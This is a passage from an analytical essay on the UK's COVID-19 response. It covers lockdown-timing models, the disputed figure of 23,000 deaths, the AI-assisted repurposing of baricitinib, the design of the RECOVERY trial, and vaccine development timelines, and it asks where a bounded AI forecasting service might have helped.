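If restrictions make infections decline at the same rate whenever they begin, the number of people who catch the virus afterwards is proportional to the number infected on the first day of restrictions. With infections growing 3.4-fold a week, acting a week earlier would prevent 1 − 1/3.4, or about 70%, of the infections in that wave.

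Arnold, Gilthorpe and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating the effects of lockdown timing on COVID-19 cases and deaths*, used a model to make a similar calculation. They divided confirmed cases in England into periods of unrestricted growth, growth under voluntary distancing, and decline under lockdown, using a program to find the best-fitting dates for the changes between periods. Cases grew by about 21% a day in the first period and 6% in the second, then shrank by 3% to 4% a day. The researchers then moved these dates a week or two earlier and ran the simulation 100,000 times.

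Knock and colleagues used a much more detailed model. It divides people by age, treats care homes separately and follows patients through hospital wards. They fitted it to deaths, hospital admissions, bed occupancy, test results and antibody surveys in each of seven English regions, and then changed the lockdown date in the model.

| Model of England | Change in timing | Deaths in the first wave |
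|---|---|---|
| Knock and colleagues | None | 48,600 |
| | One week earlier | 25,600 (15,900 to 38,400) |
| | One week later | 132,800 (91,900 to 180,700) |
| Arnold and colleagues | None | 46,400 |
| | One week earlier | 12,000 (8,900 to 14,800) |
| | Two weeks earlier | 3,100 (2,400 to 3,700) |

Knock and colleagues count deaths up to 1 July, and Arnold and colleagues up to 1 June. The ranges in brackets cover only the uncertainty that each team included in its model.

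Arnold and colleagues' result follows almost entirely from a growth rate of 21% a day. Over seven days, that is a factor of 1.21⁷, or 3.8, and 1 − 1/3.8 is 74%, the reduction they report. If confirmed cases grew partly because hospitals were testing more people, the true growth was slower and the reduction smaller. With a doubling time of five days, for example, the reduction would be 62%.

Knock and colleagues estimate a smaller reduction of 47%. Care homes may explain some of the difference. In Knock and colleagues' model, infections in care homes kept rising after the lockdown, and residents accounted for 28% of deaths by August. Arnold and colleagues assumed that deaths everywhere would fall in proportion to cases.

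Extra restrictions would have prevented many more deaths at the start of the wave than at the end. Knock and colleagues estimate that extending the first lockdown by two weeks would have prevented about 8,300 deaths by December, compared with 23,000 from starting it a week earlier. They also warn that an earlier lockdown could have led to a larger second wave unless the government also brought its autumn restrictions forward. Some of the 23,000 deaths might therefore only have been postponed.

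Results for the United States are similar. Arnold and colleagues cite a model by Pei and colleagues, who estimated that acting a week earlier would have averted 54% of the deaths reported there by 3 May, and acting two weeks earlier would have averted 89%. These models agree mainly because they share the assumption that infections would have kept growing exponentially until governments acted.

### The figure of 23,000

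The difference between Knock and colleagues' first two estimates, 48,600 and 25,600, became the most widely reported number in the UK inquiry's second report. The executive summary said modelling had "established" that a mandatory lockdown on or just after 16 March would have reduced deaths in England by 48%, or about 23,000. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry's press release, *Inquiry publishes second report and 19 recommendations* (2025), was only slightly more cautious, saying that modelling "shows" this.

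The Office for Statistics Regulation raised two objections in its February 2026 letter, one of which was that the wording overstated how certain the figure was. Knock and colleagues' interval runs from about 10,000 to 33,000 fewer deaths, and it doesn't account for the possibility that the model's assumptions are wrong.

The other objection was that the inquiry presented the 23,000 as the effect of moving the mandatory lockdown from 23 March to 16 March, when the model had also moved the voluntary measures from 16 March to about 9 March. Ferguson confirmed to the regulator that the model had moved both, which the paper had not made clear.

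In his reply, *Ben Connah to Ed Humpherson*, the inquiry's secretary accepted that "established" was too definitive and said the inquiry had tightened its checks on statistics in summaries. He pointed out that the main report used more careful language, and that Hallett had relied on all the evidence when she concluded that the lockdown should have come a week earlier. The regulator had not questioned that conclusion.

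The correction means that, to save 23,000 lives in the model, the government would have had to start acting on about 9 March, when its own senior advisers still wanted to wait. The model also can't separate the benefit of a legal order to stay at home from the benefit of asking people to keep apart. This fits another of Hallett's conclusions, that the lockdown might have been shorter or even unnecessary if the measures of 16 March had come sooner.

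### Were infections already falling?

Simon Wood, a statistician at the University of Edinburgh, argues that new infections in England peaked before the lockdown began. In *Some statistical aspects of the Covid-19 response*, Wood, Wit and colleagues (2025) work backwards from deaths to estimate when infections peaked. They consider confirmed cases useless for this because the number depends on whom hospitals test.

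Their method uses the time from infection to death, which has a median of about 23 days. The expected number of deaths on day *i* is

deaths on day *i* ≈ Σ *f*(*i* − *d*) × π(*d*)

where *f* is the number of new fatal infections on a given day and π(*d*) is the probability that a fatal infection takes *d* days to kill. They also adjust for the day of the week. A program searches for the smooth curve *f* that best reproduces the recorded deaths, and this curve turns down before the lockdown.

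Wood and colleagues also criticise the Imperial models for having the opposite answer built into their assumptions. In an influential early study of Europe, the Imperial team let the transmission rate change only on the dates when governments introduced measures. An earlier version of Knock and colleagues' model represented the rate with straight lines that changed slope at a few points. When Wood and colleagues used a flexible curve instead, both models also showed infections peaking before the lockdown.

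This is a serious objection to the claim that only a legal order could have turned the epidemic around. But it is hard to work out from deaths when infections peaked. By Wood and colleagues' own figures, about nine in ten people who die do so between 11 and 51 days after infection, so each day's deaths come from infections spread over several weeks. A method that fits smooth curves could also make a sudden drop on 24 March look like a gradual decline that began some days earlier.

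Arnold and colleagues' dates support part of Wood's argument. In their data, growth slowed between 20 and 23 March, and cases began to fall between 3 and 7 April. If changes in behaviour, including the lockdown, took 10 to 14 days to show up in confirmed cases, people must have become more careful between about 6 and 13 March, before the government asked them to. By the same reasoning, infections peaked between 20 and 28 March, so the peak could have come before or after the lockdown.

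If many people changed their behaviour on their own, the counterfactual models probably overstate what an earlier announcement would have achieved. The models shift the whole slowdown a week earlier, including the part the government did not cause. People may have been reacting to news from Italy, for example, which would have arrived on the same day whatever ministers in London did.

Wood's argument is a much weaker objection to acting earlier in some form. Nobody disputes that infections grew very quickly in early March. If voluntary distancing was enough to stop the growth, the government could have asked for it sooner, and this would have done less harm than a lockdown.

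### The costs of restrictions

The models of England count infections, deaths and days in lockdown, but not the harms caused by staying at home. Hallett lists disrupted childhoods, late diagnoses of other diseases, greater inequality, and damage to mental health and the economy. She also found that none of the four governments looked closely enough at these harms before imposing the lockdown.

Wood and colleagues try to compare the losses with the benefits in years of life. They estimate that the widening gap in life expectancy between rich and poor areas after the 2008 financial crisis amounts to 9 to 12 million years of life lost for Britain's current population. By their reading of Imperial's early models, measures against COVID-19 could have saved about 3 million. Since the economic shock of 2020 was larger than the one in 2008, they ask why anyone should expect it to do less harm.

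The comparison shows that economic harm can cause deaths on a similar scale, but not that the restrictions did more harm than good. It assumes that the crisis and the government's response to it caused the whole change after 2008, and that a short, sharp recession has the same effects as a long one. It also attributes the shock to the restrictions, although frightened people would have stopped travelling and eating out anyway. Sweden relied mostly on voluntary distancing and, as Ferguson notes, people there cut their contacts enough to make infections fall.

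These costs matter more in deciding whether to impose a lockdown than in deciding when. A government that will impose one anyway can reduce the costs by starting earlier. Arnold and colleagues estimate that acting a week sooner would have shortened the full lockdown in England from 69 days to 35, because infections rose much faster than they fell. If infections double every four days, a week of growth takes about 36 days to reverse at a decline of 3.3% a day.

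This makes "wait and see" worse than it seemed. As with WHO's alarm, acting is worthwhile if *p* > *C* / (*B* + *C*), where *p* is now the probability that restrictions will prove necessary. Acting now instead of waiting a week for better evidence saves about five weeks of restrictions if they prove necessary (*B*) and wastes one week if they don't (*C*). Counting only time under restrictions, a government should therefore act now if *p* is above 1/6.

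Including the lives saved would lower the threshold further. The calculation fits mid-March better than early February, when few people in Britain had the virus and restrictions might have had to continue for months to keep it out. It also leaves out a harm of false alarms, which is that a government that closes schools unnecessarily may find it harder to close them again.

In February, ministers could also have expanded testing, worked out how to impose and lift restrictions, and told the public what might be coming, all without closing anything. If the threat had faded, they would have lost only some money and a few weeks of officials' time. Hallett found that none of the four governments planned for a lockdown or for how to end one.

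### Coordination or decision failure

British institutions coordinated badly in some respects. SAGE did not know the government's objectives, and Ferguson describes a "Chinese wall" between its independent scientists and COBR. With clearer instructions, SAGE might have discovered a week or so earlier that hospitals would be overwhelmed, since the main figures existed on 1 March.

But poor coordination cannot explain most of the delay. The Institute for Government found that the UK and devolved governments worked closely together in early 2020 and announced the lockdown jointly. The inquiry thought that the devolved governments relied too much on London to lead. Good coordination therefore made all four governments late together. Until mid-March, ministers and their senior scientists also broadly agreed on a plan to wait.

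The failure in February was mainly one of decision-making. The government knew that a large share of the population might catch a lethal virus, had the power to prepare, and had received no scientific advice against doing so. The UK Government (2026) has since accepted that its predecessor failed to respond quickly enough. The two weeks before 16 March are less clear-cut. The fault then lay largely with the advice, because ministers who followed it had no clear warning that it was wrong.

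The same classification probably holds for many other governments, since each could have acted alone and several did. Arnold and colleagues list nine European countries that imposed national lockdowns between 9 and 16 March, beginning with Italy. Their epidemics were at different stages, so they are unlikely to have all reached a threshold in their own data that week. Ministers were probably responding to the sight of Italian hospitals filling up and to one another's decisions. Waiting for others to go first is a mild coordination problem, but none of these governments needed the others' agreement to act.

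### What a forecasting service could have changed

In this part of the response, a bounded AI service could have helped most by meeting the demand for a second fatality estimate. Given the results from the evacuation flights and the cruise ship, it could have repeated Imperial's analysis, tried other assumptions and adjusted the result for Britain's age structure within a day. Current AI agents can do this kind of work. If SAGE had accepted the results as independent confirmation, the service could have saved most of the 15 days between 11 and 26 February.

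That condition would have been hard to meet, because several AI analyses of the same twelve flights would share the same small sample, and copies of one model might share the same mistakes. The cruise ship offered separate evidence, but Ferguson doubted that wealthy passengers with good medical care in Japan represented the British population. The service would have been most useful for showing that even the most optimistic assumptions led to an unacceptable number of deaths.

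It could also have relieved an exhausted team. In January and February, between four and ten of Imperial's staff and students did nothing but watch Chinese government and scientific websites for new information. Ferguson says he worked at least 18 hours a day, seven days a week, from January to March, and that his team could not have produced more. He regrets that nobody formally compared the costs of overreacting and underreacting, and says his group lacked the capacity to do it.

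An AI service could have made that comparison every morning for a range of scenarios. Ministers would still have had to say how they weighed deaths, schooling and jobs before it could rank the options. If they had not, it could have shown which option was best under each set of priorities. This might have exposed the assumption about turning patients away from hospitals, since few ministers would have openly chosen to do that.

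Forecasting what people will do is harder. Wood and colleagues complain that nobody had tested how well the models could predict the effects of restrictions. They say that Imperial projected about 35,000 first-wave deaths for a policy like Sweden's, and that about 6,000 people died. Ferguson replies that Sweden in effect suppressed the virus, so critics should compare its deaths with his projection for suppression. They disagree about how to classify Sweden's policy, which depends on how much Swedes chose to stay at home. Like the modellers, an AI forecaster in March 2020 would have had no modern lockdowns outside China to learn from.

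A lack of sophisticated modelling was not the main obstacle to acting. On 12 February, Ferguson said on the radio programme *Today* that the world was in the early stages of a lethal pandemic. Wood and colleagues report that Dominic Cummings, Johnson's chief adviser, told the inquiry that Imperial's report of 16 March had almost no influence on the decision to lock down. He had turned to a mathematician, a chemist and two AI experts, who assumed exponential growth and urged extreme suppression at once. Their simple calculation mattered because Cummings was willing to press it on the prime minister.

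A service that ministers could question privately might have had some of the same effect. The Week reports that many of them lacked confidence in their ability to understand technical material. A minister could have asked what happens if infections double every four days and the advisers are wrong about the peak, and kept asking until the answer made sense. If the service had brought the restrictions forward by three days, about 40% fewer people would have been infected when they began. Gaining three days earlier, when Wuhan had a few thousand infections and no government was ready to act, would have brought far less benefit.

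The autumn of 2020 is a reason to keep expectations low. By then Britain had much better data, more testing and a growing understanding of the virus, and Hallett says every government had ample warning of a second wave. Scotland quickly used strict local measures and avoided a national lockdown that autumn. In England, ministers did not impose a short lockdown in late September or early October, when it might have worked, and then imposed a longer one on 5 November. Ferguson recalls that by September policymakers seemed to have forgotten a central message of his team's March reports, that infections would rebound whenever restrictions ended.

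## Finding treatments that work

In January 2020, scientists at BenevolentAI, a London company that uses AI to look for drugs, spent 48 hours searching for an existing medicine that might treat COVID-19. They chose baricitinib, a pill for rheumatoid arthritis, and published the idea in early February. The drug did help, but the FDA did not authorise it for COVID-19 until November. The case allows an unusually direct comparison between a bounded AI task and the work many institutions then had to do together.

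### How the search worked

BenevolentAI already had a knowledge graph, a database that stores biomedical facts as a network. Each node is a drug, protein, disease or biological process, and each link is a relationship, such as a drug blocking a protein. Most links come from curated databases, but software extracted nearly a fifth of them from scientific papers alone.

*Expert-Augmented Computational Drug Repurposing Identified Baricitinib as a Treatment for COVID-19* (Smith, Oechsle and colleagues, 2021) describes the steps. The graph contained little about coronaviruses, so the team ran its language software over recent papers and added about 40,000 links. They then searched the graph for the human proteins most closely associated with the virus and got 556. A second program mapped how these proteins affect one another and sorted them into clusters. One small cluster contained proteins that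 help cells take in material from outside, a process called endocytosis. This suggested that the virus entered cells this way.

The scientists expanded the graph with more proteins involved in endocytosis and in inflammation, because an overactive immune response was killing many patients. They then searched it for approved drugs that act on both processes and found 16, but nine of those bound the endocytosis proteins too weakly to be useful.

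For the rest, the team compared the drug concentration needed with the concentration a normal dose produces in the blood. This check can be roughly repeated with the published figures. The dissociation constant, *K*d, is the concentration at which a drug occupies half of its target protein. For baricitinib and AAK1, one of the endocytosis proteins, it is 10^−7.88 moles per litre, or 13 nanomolar (nM). Baricitinib is two to five times less potent in living cells, so it needs to reach 26 to 66 nM.

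| Drug | *K*d for AAK1 | Needed in cells | Peak unbound level in blood |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baricitinib | 13 nM | 26–66 nM | 68 nM |
| Sunitinib | 11 nM | 11–55 nM | 8 nM |
| Fedratinib | 35 nM | 1,000–3,500 nM | 170 nM |
| Ruxolitinib | 3,500 nM | 25,000 nM | 45 nM |

Only baricitinib passes, and only just, since its level falls between doses.

Smith and colleagues all worked for BenevolentAI and wrote their account after the drug had succeeded. They acknowledge that the method was not "push-button" and that experts steered it throughout. The method still fits the definition of a bounded service fairly well, because the team gave the software a narrow question and it produced a short list that people could inspect.

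The search may have found a good drug partly for the wrong reason. The new idea was that baricitinib would keep the virus out of cells, and laboratory tests on human liver cells later supported this. But doctors already knew that the drug reduced inflammation, which could explain most of the benefit. Nicholas White, in an expert report for the UK Covid-19 Inquiry, points out that patients' virus levels had usually fallen a lot by the time they reached hospital.

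Drugs related to baricitinib give mixed evidence. *The AI-Assisted Identification and Clinical Efficacy of Baricitinib* (Richardson, Robinson and colleagues, 2022), a review by BenevolentAI staff and others, reports that tofacitinib reduced deaths in a trial of 289 patients, although nobody expected it to block the virus. Ruxolitinib, which the search that identified baricitinib had flagged as a weaker candidate, did not reduce deaths in large trials.

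### From proposal to treatment

Doctors in Milan gave baricitinib to four patients in spring 2020 and all four recovered, but this proved little without a comparison group. In *Can artificial intelligence identify effective COVID‐19 therapies?*, Schultz, Vera and Sinclair (2020) described the improvement as a correlation that should lead to placebo-controlled trials. Richardson and colleagues say that early results from Italy and Spain helped persuade the US National Institute of Allergy and Infectious Diseases to run such a trial.

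In that trial, ACTT-2, all patients received the antiviral remdesivir, and half also received baricitinib. According to *Current Therapeutics for COVID-19*, it enrolled 1,033 patients at 67 sites in eight countries. Those on baricitinib recovered faster. Their death rate was 35% lower, but the margin of error ran from 61% lower to 9% higher, so the trial could not show that the drug saved lives. *Remdesivir and Its Combination With Repurposed Drugs as COVID-19 Therapeutics* records that the FDA authorised the combination on 19 November 2020.

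| Dates in 2020 | Days | Stage |
|---|---|---|
| January | 2 | BenevolentAI's search |
| 4 February to 8 May | 94 | First patients, and preparation of ACTT-2 |
| 8 May to 1 July | 54 | Enrolment |
| 1 to 29 July | 28 | Follow-up of the last patients |
| 29 July to 14 September | 47 | Analysis, up to the first announcement of results |
| 14 September to 19 November | 66 | Application to the FDA and authorisation |

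The search therefore took 2 days out of about 290, or 0.7%. It could reasonably also include the time the team spent deciding to look for a drug and writing up the result. Counting the whole period from the publication of the genome on 11 January to the article on 4 February raises the share to 8%. Neither figure includes the years the company had spent building its graph.

Firm evidence on deaths took much longer. RECOVERY, a British trial of many COVID-19 treatments, began testing baricitinib on 2 February 2021, a year after the proposal. *Baricitinib in patients admitted to hospital with COVID-19 (RECOVERY)* (Abani, Abbas and colleagues, 2022) reports that 12% of the 4,148 patients offered the drug died within 28 days, compared with 14% of the 4,008 who were not. After adjustment for age, the death rate was 13% lower in the group offered the drug. The search took 0.2% of the total time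 up to the publication of the full results on 30 July 2022.

### Why RECOVERY was fast

RECOVERY answered other questions much sooner. Horby (2025), *Witness Statement of Professor Sir Peter Horby*, describes how the trial began. On 1 March 2020, Horby asked two experts at Oxford for advice on designing a large trial. His co-leader, Martin Landray, had drafted a protocol by 6 March. England's chief medical officer endorsed the plan on 10 March, and the first patient joined on 19 March. An AI service that drafted the protocol instantly could have saved a few days at most.

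Within 100 days, the trial had shown that hydroxychloroquine and the HIV drug lopinavir–ritonavir did not help hospital patients. It had also shown that dexamethasone, a cheap steroid, reduced deaths by about a third among patients on ventilators and about a fifth among others who needed oxygen.

The protocol required little work from overworked hospital staff. A doctor enrolled a patient online, and a computer randomly assigned the patient to usual care alone or usual care plus a drug. The main outcome was whether the patient was alive 28 days later. Staff filled in one short follow-up form, and much of the other information came from routine health records. Patients could join several comparisons at once, and the organisers could add or drop drugs without starting a new trial.

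The trial also had nationwide support, and 177 NHS hospital organisations eventually took part. Britain's health research institute received 1,600 applications for priority support for COVID-19 studies and approved 101, according to White. The institute put RECOVERY in the top category, which mattered because trials compete for the same patients and nurses. According to the RECOVERY trial website, 10,000 patients joined in the first two months.

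After the 2009 flu pandemic, the research institute commissioned eight "hibernated" studies to start in an emergency, and one of them informed RECOVERY. Horby had also applied for money to run a trial in China. By the time the funders agreed, the epidemic there was under control and the trial would have lacked patients, so they asked him to consider moving it.

RECOVERY is evidence that more coordination is not always better. Horby says that Britain did little to align its trials with international ones, and that countries that tried harder to align theirs mostly failed to get timely results. He recommends sometimes "putting your head down and going it alone". The coordination that worked was within a single health service, where a few people had the authority to approve decisions.

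Even there, extra committees caused delays. On 12 October 2021, Horby's team began asking to test the antiviral molnupiravir. The panel that recommended drugs for trials had disbanded. Officials reconvened it, but it did not formally recommend molnupiravir until 13 December. Horby and the chief medical officer accepted the recommendation the same day.

### Ten small trials or one large one

Most researchers elsewhere ran their own small trials. Kevin Bugin and Janet Woodcock of the FDA found that only about 5% of trial arms (the groups within a trial that receive different treatments) were both randomised and large enough to be informative. According to PharmTech (2021), Woodcock gave the same percentage for whole trials, out of more than 400. The 251 randomised trials examined in *Transparency and reporting characteristics of COVID-19 randomized controlled trials* had a median of 101 patients.

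To see why this is too few, suppose 30% of patients die with usual care and a new drug cuts this to 20%. In a trial of 100 patients, half of whom get the drug, we would expect 15 deaths without it and 10 with it. But if the drug did nothing, luck alone would produce a gap of five or more deaths about a third of the time. In a trial of 1,000 patients, we would expect 150 deaths without the drug and 100 with it, and luck alone would produce a gap that large less than 0.1% of the time.

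Statistical power is the probability that a trial will detect an effect that really exists. Researchers usually count an effect as detected if luck would produce so large a difference less than 5% of the time. With *n* patients in each group and death rates of *p*₁ and *p*₂,

power ≈ Φ( (*p*₁ − *p*₂) / √[(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)) / *n*] − 1.96 )

where Φ(*x*) is the share of a normal distribution that lies below *x*.

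| Patients in the trial | Power if deaths fall from 30% to 20% | Power if deaths fall from 30% to 24% |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 21% | 10% |
| 1,000 | 96% | 57% |
| 4,000 | Over 99% | 99% |

If ten hospitals each run a trial of 100 patients, only about two will detect the larger effect, and doctors will think the evidence conflicts. If the drug is useless, there is a 22% chance that at least one of the ten will appear to show a benefit (1 − 0.975¹⁰). The second column shows why RECOVERY needed thousands of patients, since most of the drugs that worked reduced deaths by a fifth or less.

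Tocilizumab, another arthritis drug, is a real example. White's report compares eight trials that came before RECOVERY's result and included 2,733 patients in total. Their estimates ranged from a death rate 32% lower with the drug to a death rate two and a half times as high, and only one trial found a clear reduction. RECOVERY's trial of 4,116 patients found a 15% reduction, with a margin of error from 6% to 24%.

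Ten identical trials of 100 patients contain almost as much information as one of 1,000, and a bounded AI service could update the combined result every day. But combining small trials works only if they test the same drug on similar patients, measure the same outcome and report their results even when they are disappointing. The eight trials of baricitinib and similar drugs before RECOVERY suggested a 43% reduction in deaths, over three times what RECOVERY found, and the margins of error do not overlap. Richardson and colleagues attribute the gap to better care and to the other drugs RECOVERY's patients were taking, since 95% were on steroids. That is plausible, but small trials with striking results are also the most likely to get noticed.

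Many patients never took part in a trial. Horby notes that American doctors gave more than 100,000 people convalescent plasma, the antibody-rich part of recovered patients' blood, outside randomised trials. The RECOVERY trial needed only 11,558 patients to show that plasma did not help people in hospital. But RECOVERY itself enrolled only about 10% of British COVID-19 patients in hospital. With 20%, it would have recruited enough patients for each comparison in about half the time.

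Hallett's *Module 4 Chair's Statement* cites an estimate that dexamethasone had saved 22,000 lives in the UK and 1 million worldwide by March 2021. Over the roughly 270 days from the trial result to then, that averages about 80 lives a day in the UK and 3,700 worldwide. These figures assume the drug worked as well everywhere as it did in the trial, which is optimistic for hospitals short of oxygen. Still, finding this treatment a few weeks later would have led to many more deaths.

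### Would better candidates have helped?

RECOVERY evaluated 16 COVID-19 treatments, four of which reduced deaths. If half of the 16 had worked, the trial could have found eight useful drugs with the same effort. Choosing better treatments to test would therefore have been valuable, particularly in Britain, where good trials already existed.

Human experts did not choose especially well. On 9 March 2020, a government advisory group ranked remdesivir first for a hospital trial, followed by lopinavir–ritonavir, interferon and steroids. The steroid dexamethasone turned out to be the pandemic's most important treatment, though some experts had expected steroids to do harm. From September 2020 to July 2021, the panel that took over this work received 336 nominations and recommended 30. An AI service could have checked the evidence for every nomination in a day and perhaps noticed a neglected candidate.

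It is less clear that AI would have found more effective treatments. Smith and colleagues mention another team that used a knowledge graph to propose 41 drugs. The list included steroids, but also hydroxychloroquine, and most of the rest had not gone through randomised trials by 2021. Current models can read far more of the literature, but in early 2020 it did not contain the crucial fact of how much of the damage in hospital patients came from their own immune systems.

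AI could make a bigger difference by designing new drugs. In 2020, no approved antiviral had been designed for coronaviruses. Paxlovid works best early in the illness, when dexamethasone doesn't help, so the need to design a drug did delay early treatment. Pfizer's chemists first made nirmatrelvir, Paxlovid's main ingredient, in July 2020, and the FDA authorised Paxlovid 17 months later, in December 2021. Faster design would have brought Paxlovid forward by a few months at most, unless companies and regulators had also shortened the testing.

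Few AI-designed treatments for outbreaks have reached human trials. In 2023, Insilico Medicine got permission to test ISM3312, a coronavirus antiviral it had designed with AI, and Generate:Biomedicines began testing GB-0669, an antibody against SARS-CoV-2 it had developed with machine learning. Early trials like these mainly check safety and dose, and no large trial has yet shown that either drug saves lives. A September 2026 review, *Mechanism-aware and safety-validated AI for drug repurposing*, still cites baricitinib as one of the clearest cases of an AI-assisted idea that later worked in patients.

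AI design is promising for antibodies because the virus keeps changing. One antibody combination reduced deaths in RECOVERY among patients who had not yet made their own antibodies, but the Omicron variant largely escaped it. AI could propose a replacement within days of a new variant. Regulators would then have to decide how much of the original evidence still applied. If they required a full new trial, the next variant could easily arrive before the trial ended.

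### What held treatments up

For drugs that already existed, most of the avoidable delay came from a failure of coordination. There were plenty of patients and willing doctors, but the doctors split their efforts among hundreds of trials that could not show whether a drug worked. If they had all agreed on a few large trials in March 2020, they would have avoided much of the delay. The RECOVERY trial shows that this was possible, although Britain had unusual capacity, with a national health service, experienced trial units and linked records.

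Baricitinib's 94-day wait for ACTT-2 was mostly of this kind too. If RECOVERY had included the drug from the start, the trial might have had an answer by summer 2020, several months before the FDA's authorisation. But including it would have left fewer patients for some other comparison, so someone would still have had to choose between drugs. Another part of the delay was unavoidable, because a trial that measures deaths at 28 days has to follow each patient for that long.

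New antivirals and antibodies had to be designed before anyone could test them, so they are a partial exception to the claim that design was quick.

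## Designing and proving a vaccine

Scientists published the virus's genome on 11 January 2020. On 8 December, 332 days later, a nurse in Coventry gave a 90-year-old woman the first dose of a fully tested COVID-19 vaccine outside a trial. In her statement on the UK inquiry's fourth report, Hallett notes that a new vaccine can normally take 10 to 20 years to develop.

The first two vaccines to pass a large trial came from Moderna, a young American company, and from Pfizer working with the German company BioNTech. Both vaccines use messenger RNA (mRNA), a molecule that carries instructions for making a protein. Cells follow these instructions to make one of the virus's proteins, and the immune system learns to recognise it.

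| Stage in 2020 | Moderna | Pfizer and BioNTech |
|---|---|---|
| Design | 2 days (to 13 January) | |
| First batch | 25 days (to 7 February) | |
| Checks and permission to start a trial | 38 days (to 16 March) | 103 days for all three steps (to 23 April) |
| Small trials of safety and dose | 133 days (to 27 July) | 95 days (to 27 July) |
| Large trial | 126 days (to 30 November) | 114 days (to 18 November) |
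| Authorisation | 18 days (to 18 December) | 14 days (to 2 December) |
| First dose outside a trial | 3 days (to 21 December) | 6 days (to 8 December) |
| Total | 345 days | 332 days |

Moderna spent 0.6% of its total time on design. It injected its first volunteer 38 days before BioNTech did, but lost that lead before the large trials, which began on the same day. Pfizer, BioNTech's partner, had far more experience running such trials and finished first.

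Two days is a lower limit for vaccine design. BioNTech began work about two weeks after the genome was published and took four candidates into human trials. The two leading candidates produced similar antibodies, so BioNTech needed data on volunteers' reactions to choose between them. It settled on one only in late July, largely because that one caused fewer side effects.

### Why Moderna's design took two days

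The obvious target was the spike protein, which the virus uses to enter cells. Spike is awkward to copy because it changes shape during entry, and antibodies against the later shape do little to prevent infection. By 2017, American researchers working on MERS had found a way to hold that virus's spike in its earlier shape. They replaced two of its amino acids, the building blocks of proteins, with proline, which is unusually stiff.

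When the genome of the new coronavirus appeared, scientists at Moderna and the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) found the matching positions, 986 and 987 out of 1,273, and made the same two changes. BioNTech's final vaccine also has them.

The mRNA technology was also ready. In 2005 Katalin Karikó and Drew Weissman showed that altering one of RNA's four letters prevents much of the inflammation that RNA otherwise causes. Other researchers developed fatty particles that carry RNA into cells, and in 2018 regulators approved a drug that uses them. Hallett adds that scientists had conceived many mRNA vaccines as cancer treatments.

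The experience of the German company CureVac suggests how much this earlier work mattered. Its mRNA vaccine had the same two changes to the spike but used unaltered RNA. In a large trial that ended in 2021, it was 48% effective, compared with about 95% for its two rivals. The unaltered RNA may not explain the whole gap, because CureVac also used a lower dose and faced newer variants. Still, being able to design a vaccine in days didn't guarantee a highly effective one.

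An AI service with the genome and the MERS results could have repeated Moderna's design in minutes, which would have saved less than two days. If nobody had studied MERS, the service would have had to discover on its own how to stabilise the spike, a much harder task, but success would have saved years.

### HIV, a much harder target

In 1984 the US health secretary hoped to have an HIV vaccine ready for testing in about two years. More than 40 years later, regulators have not approved one.

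HIV mutates so quickly that one patient can carry a huge variety of strains. Sugars cover most of the protein that a vaccine would target. The virus also inserts its genes into the patient's cells, so a vaccine has very little time to act before the infection becomes permanent. Almost nobody clears HIV naturally, so designers have no successful immune response to imitate, whereas a COVID-19 vaccine can copy the one that helps people recover.

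On 3 February 2020, while Moderna was finishing its first batch of COVID-19 vaccine, NIH announced that it had stopped a large HIV vaccine trial in South Africa. Of the 5,407 volunteers, 129 had caught HIV after receiving the vaccine and 123 after a placebo.

The South African trial had funding, volunteers, laboratories and a working regulator. Better coordination could have produced the same disappointing result sooner, but not an effective vaccine. The main obstacle to an HIV vaccine is design. We can't infer from the speed of vaccine design in 2020 how long it will take for the next virus, because that depends on whether the virus resembles one that researchers have already studied and on how well the immune system copes with it.

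### Waiting for immune systems and infections

Biology accounted for some of the remaining 330 days. Pfizer's volunteers received two doses 21 days apart, and Moderna's 28 days apart. The immune response then takes another week or two to develop. In the small trials, doctors also had to give low doses before higher ones and watch for harm.

In the large trials, researchers gave half the volunteers the vaccine and half a placebo, then waited until enough of them had fallen ill to compare the two groups. In Pfizer's final analysis, 8 vaccinated volunteers and 162 volunteers on placebo had COVID-19. The groups were almost the same size, so the vaccine's efficacy, the share of cases it prevents, was 1 − 8/162, or 95%.

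We can estimate how long such a trial takes. With *n* people in each group, a monthly rate of illness *r* among the unvaccinated, and efficacy *E*,

cases per month ≈ *n* × *r* × (2 − *E*)

Pfizer had about 18,000 people in each group of its main analysis. If 0.5% of unvaccinated people fall ill each month and efficacy is 95%, there will be about 95 cases a month, and the trial will reach 170 in 1.8 months. If only 0.1% fall ill each month, it will take nine months. A trial therefore goes faster where the epidemic is worse. Oxford University, which developed a vaccine with AstraZeneca, ran trials in Brazil and South Africa as well as Britain, where infections had fallen by the summer.

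Larger trials could shorten this wait, since a trial with twice as many volunteers reaches the same number of cases in half the time. A more controversial option is a challenge trial, in which researchers deliberately infect vaccinated volunteers. It needs only a few dozen people and a few weeks. But researchers must first prepare a safe dose of the virus, and results from healthy young adults may not apply to the elderly people who most need protection. Britain started the world's first COVID-19 challenge study, with 36 unvaccinated volunteers, in March 2021, when vaccination was already under way.

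At the end of its trial, Pfizer was waiting for safety data rather than infections. It announced on 9 November that the vaccine worked, based on 94 cases, but the FDA wanted half the volunteers to have had at least two months of follow-up after their second dose, because serious side effects of earlier vaccines had usually appeared within about six weeks. Pfizer reached that point in the third week of November. Two months plus the 21 days between doses comes to about 81 days, so recruitment took roughly 33 of the trial's 114 days. Faster recruitment could have saved some of that time, but analyzing the cases faster would have saved almost none.

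Even the large trials were too small to find very rare harms. The Oxford vaccine caused a dangerous clotting disorder in about 15 of every million people after a first dose. If a trial gives a vaccine with this risk to 20,000 people, the chance that at least one of them develops the disorder is about one in four (1 − e^−0.3). Regulators detected the disorder after millions of people had received the vaccine. Hallett found that they identified safety concerns quickly, but recommends giving them up-to-date patient data from across the UK. An AI service could search such data every day for unusual clusters, which would make it safer to authorise a vaccine early.

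### What money and agreement saved

A company normally finishes one trial, studies the results and decides whether the next is worth paying for. It builds a factory only once it expects to sell the product. Most candidate vaccines fail, so these pauses protect shareholders. In 2020, governments removed many of the pauses by taking on the financial risk.

Moderna began its second trial on 29 May, while the first was still running, and companies prepared factories before anyone knew which vaccines worked. Kate Bingham, the first chair of Britain's Vaccine Taskforce, explained why in a witness statement to the UK Covid-19 Inquiry. She had told the prime minister that the chances of success were small but that the taskforce had to invest "up-front at risk" if the country wanted any vaccine.

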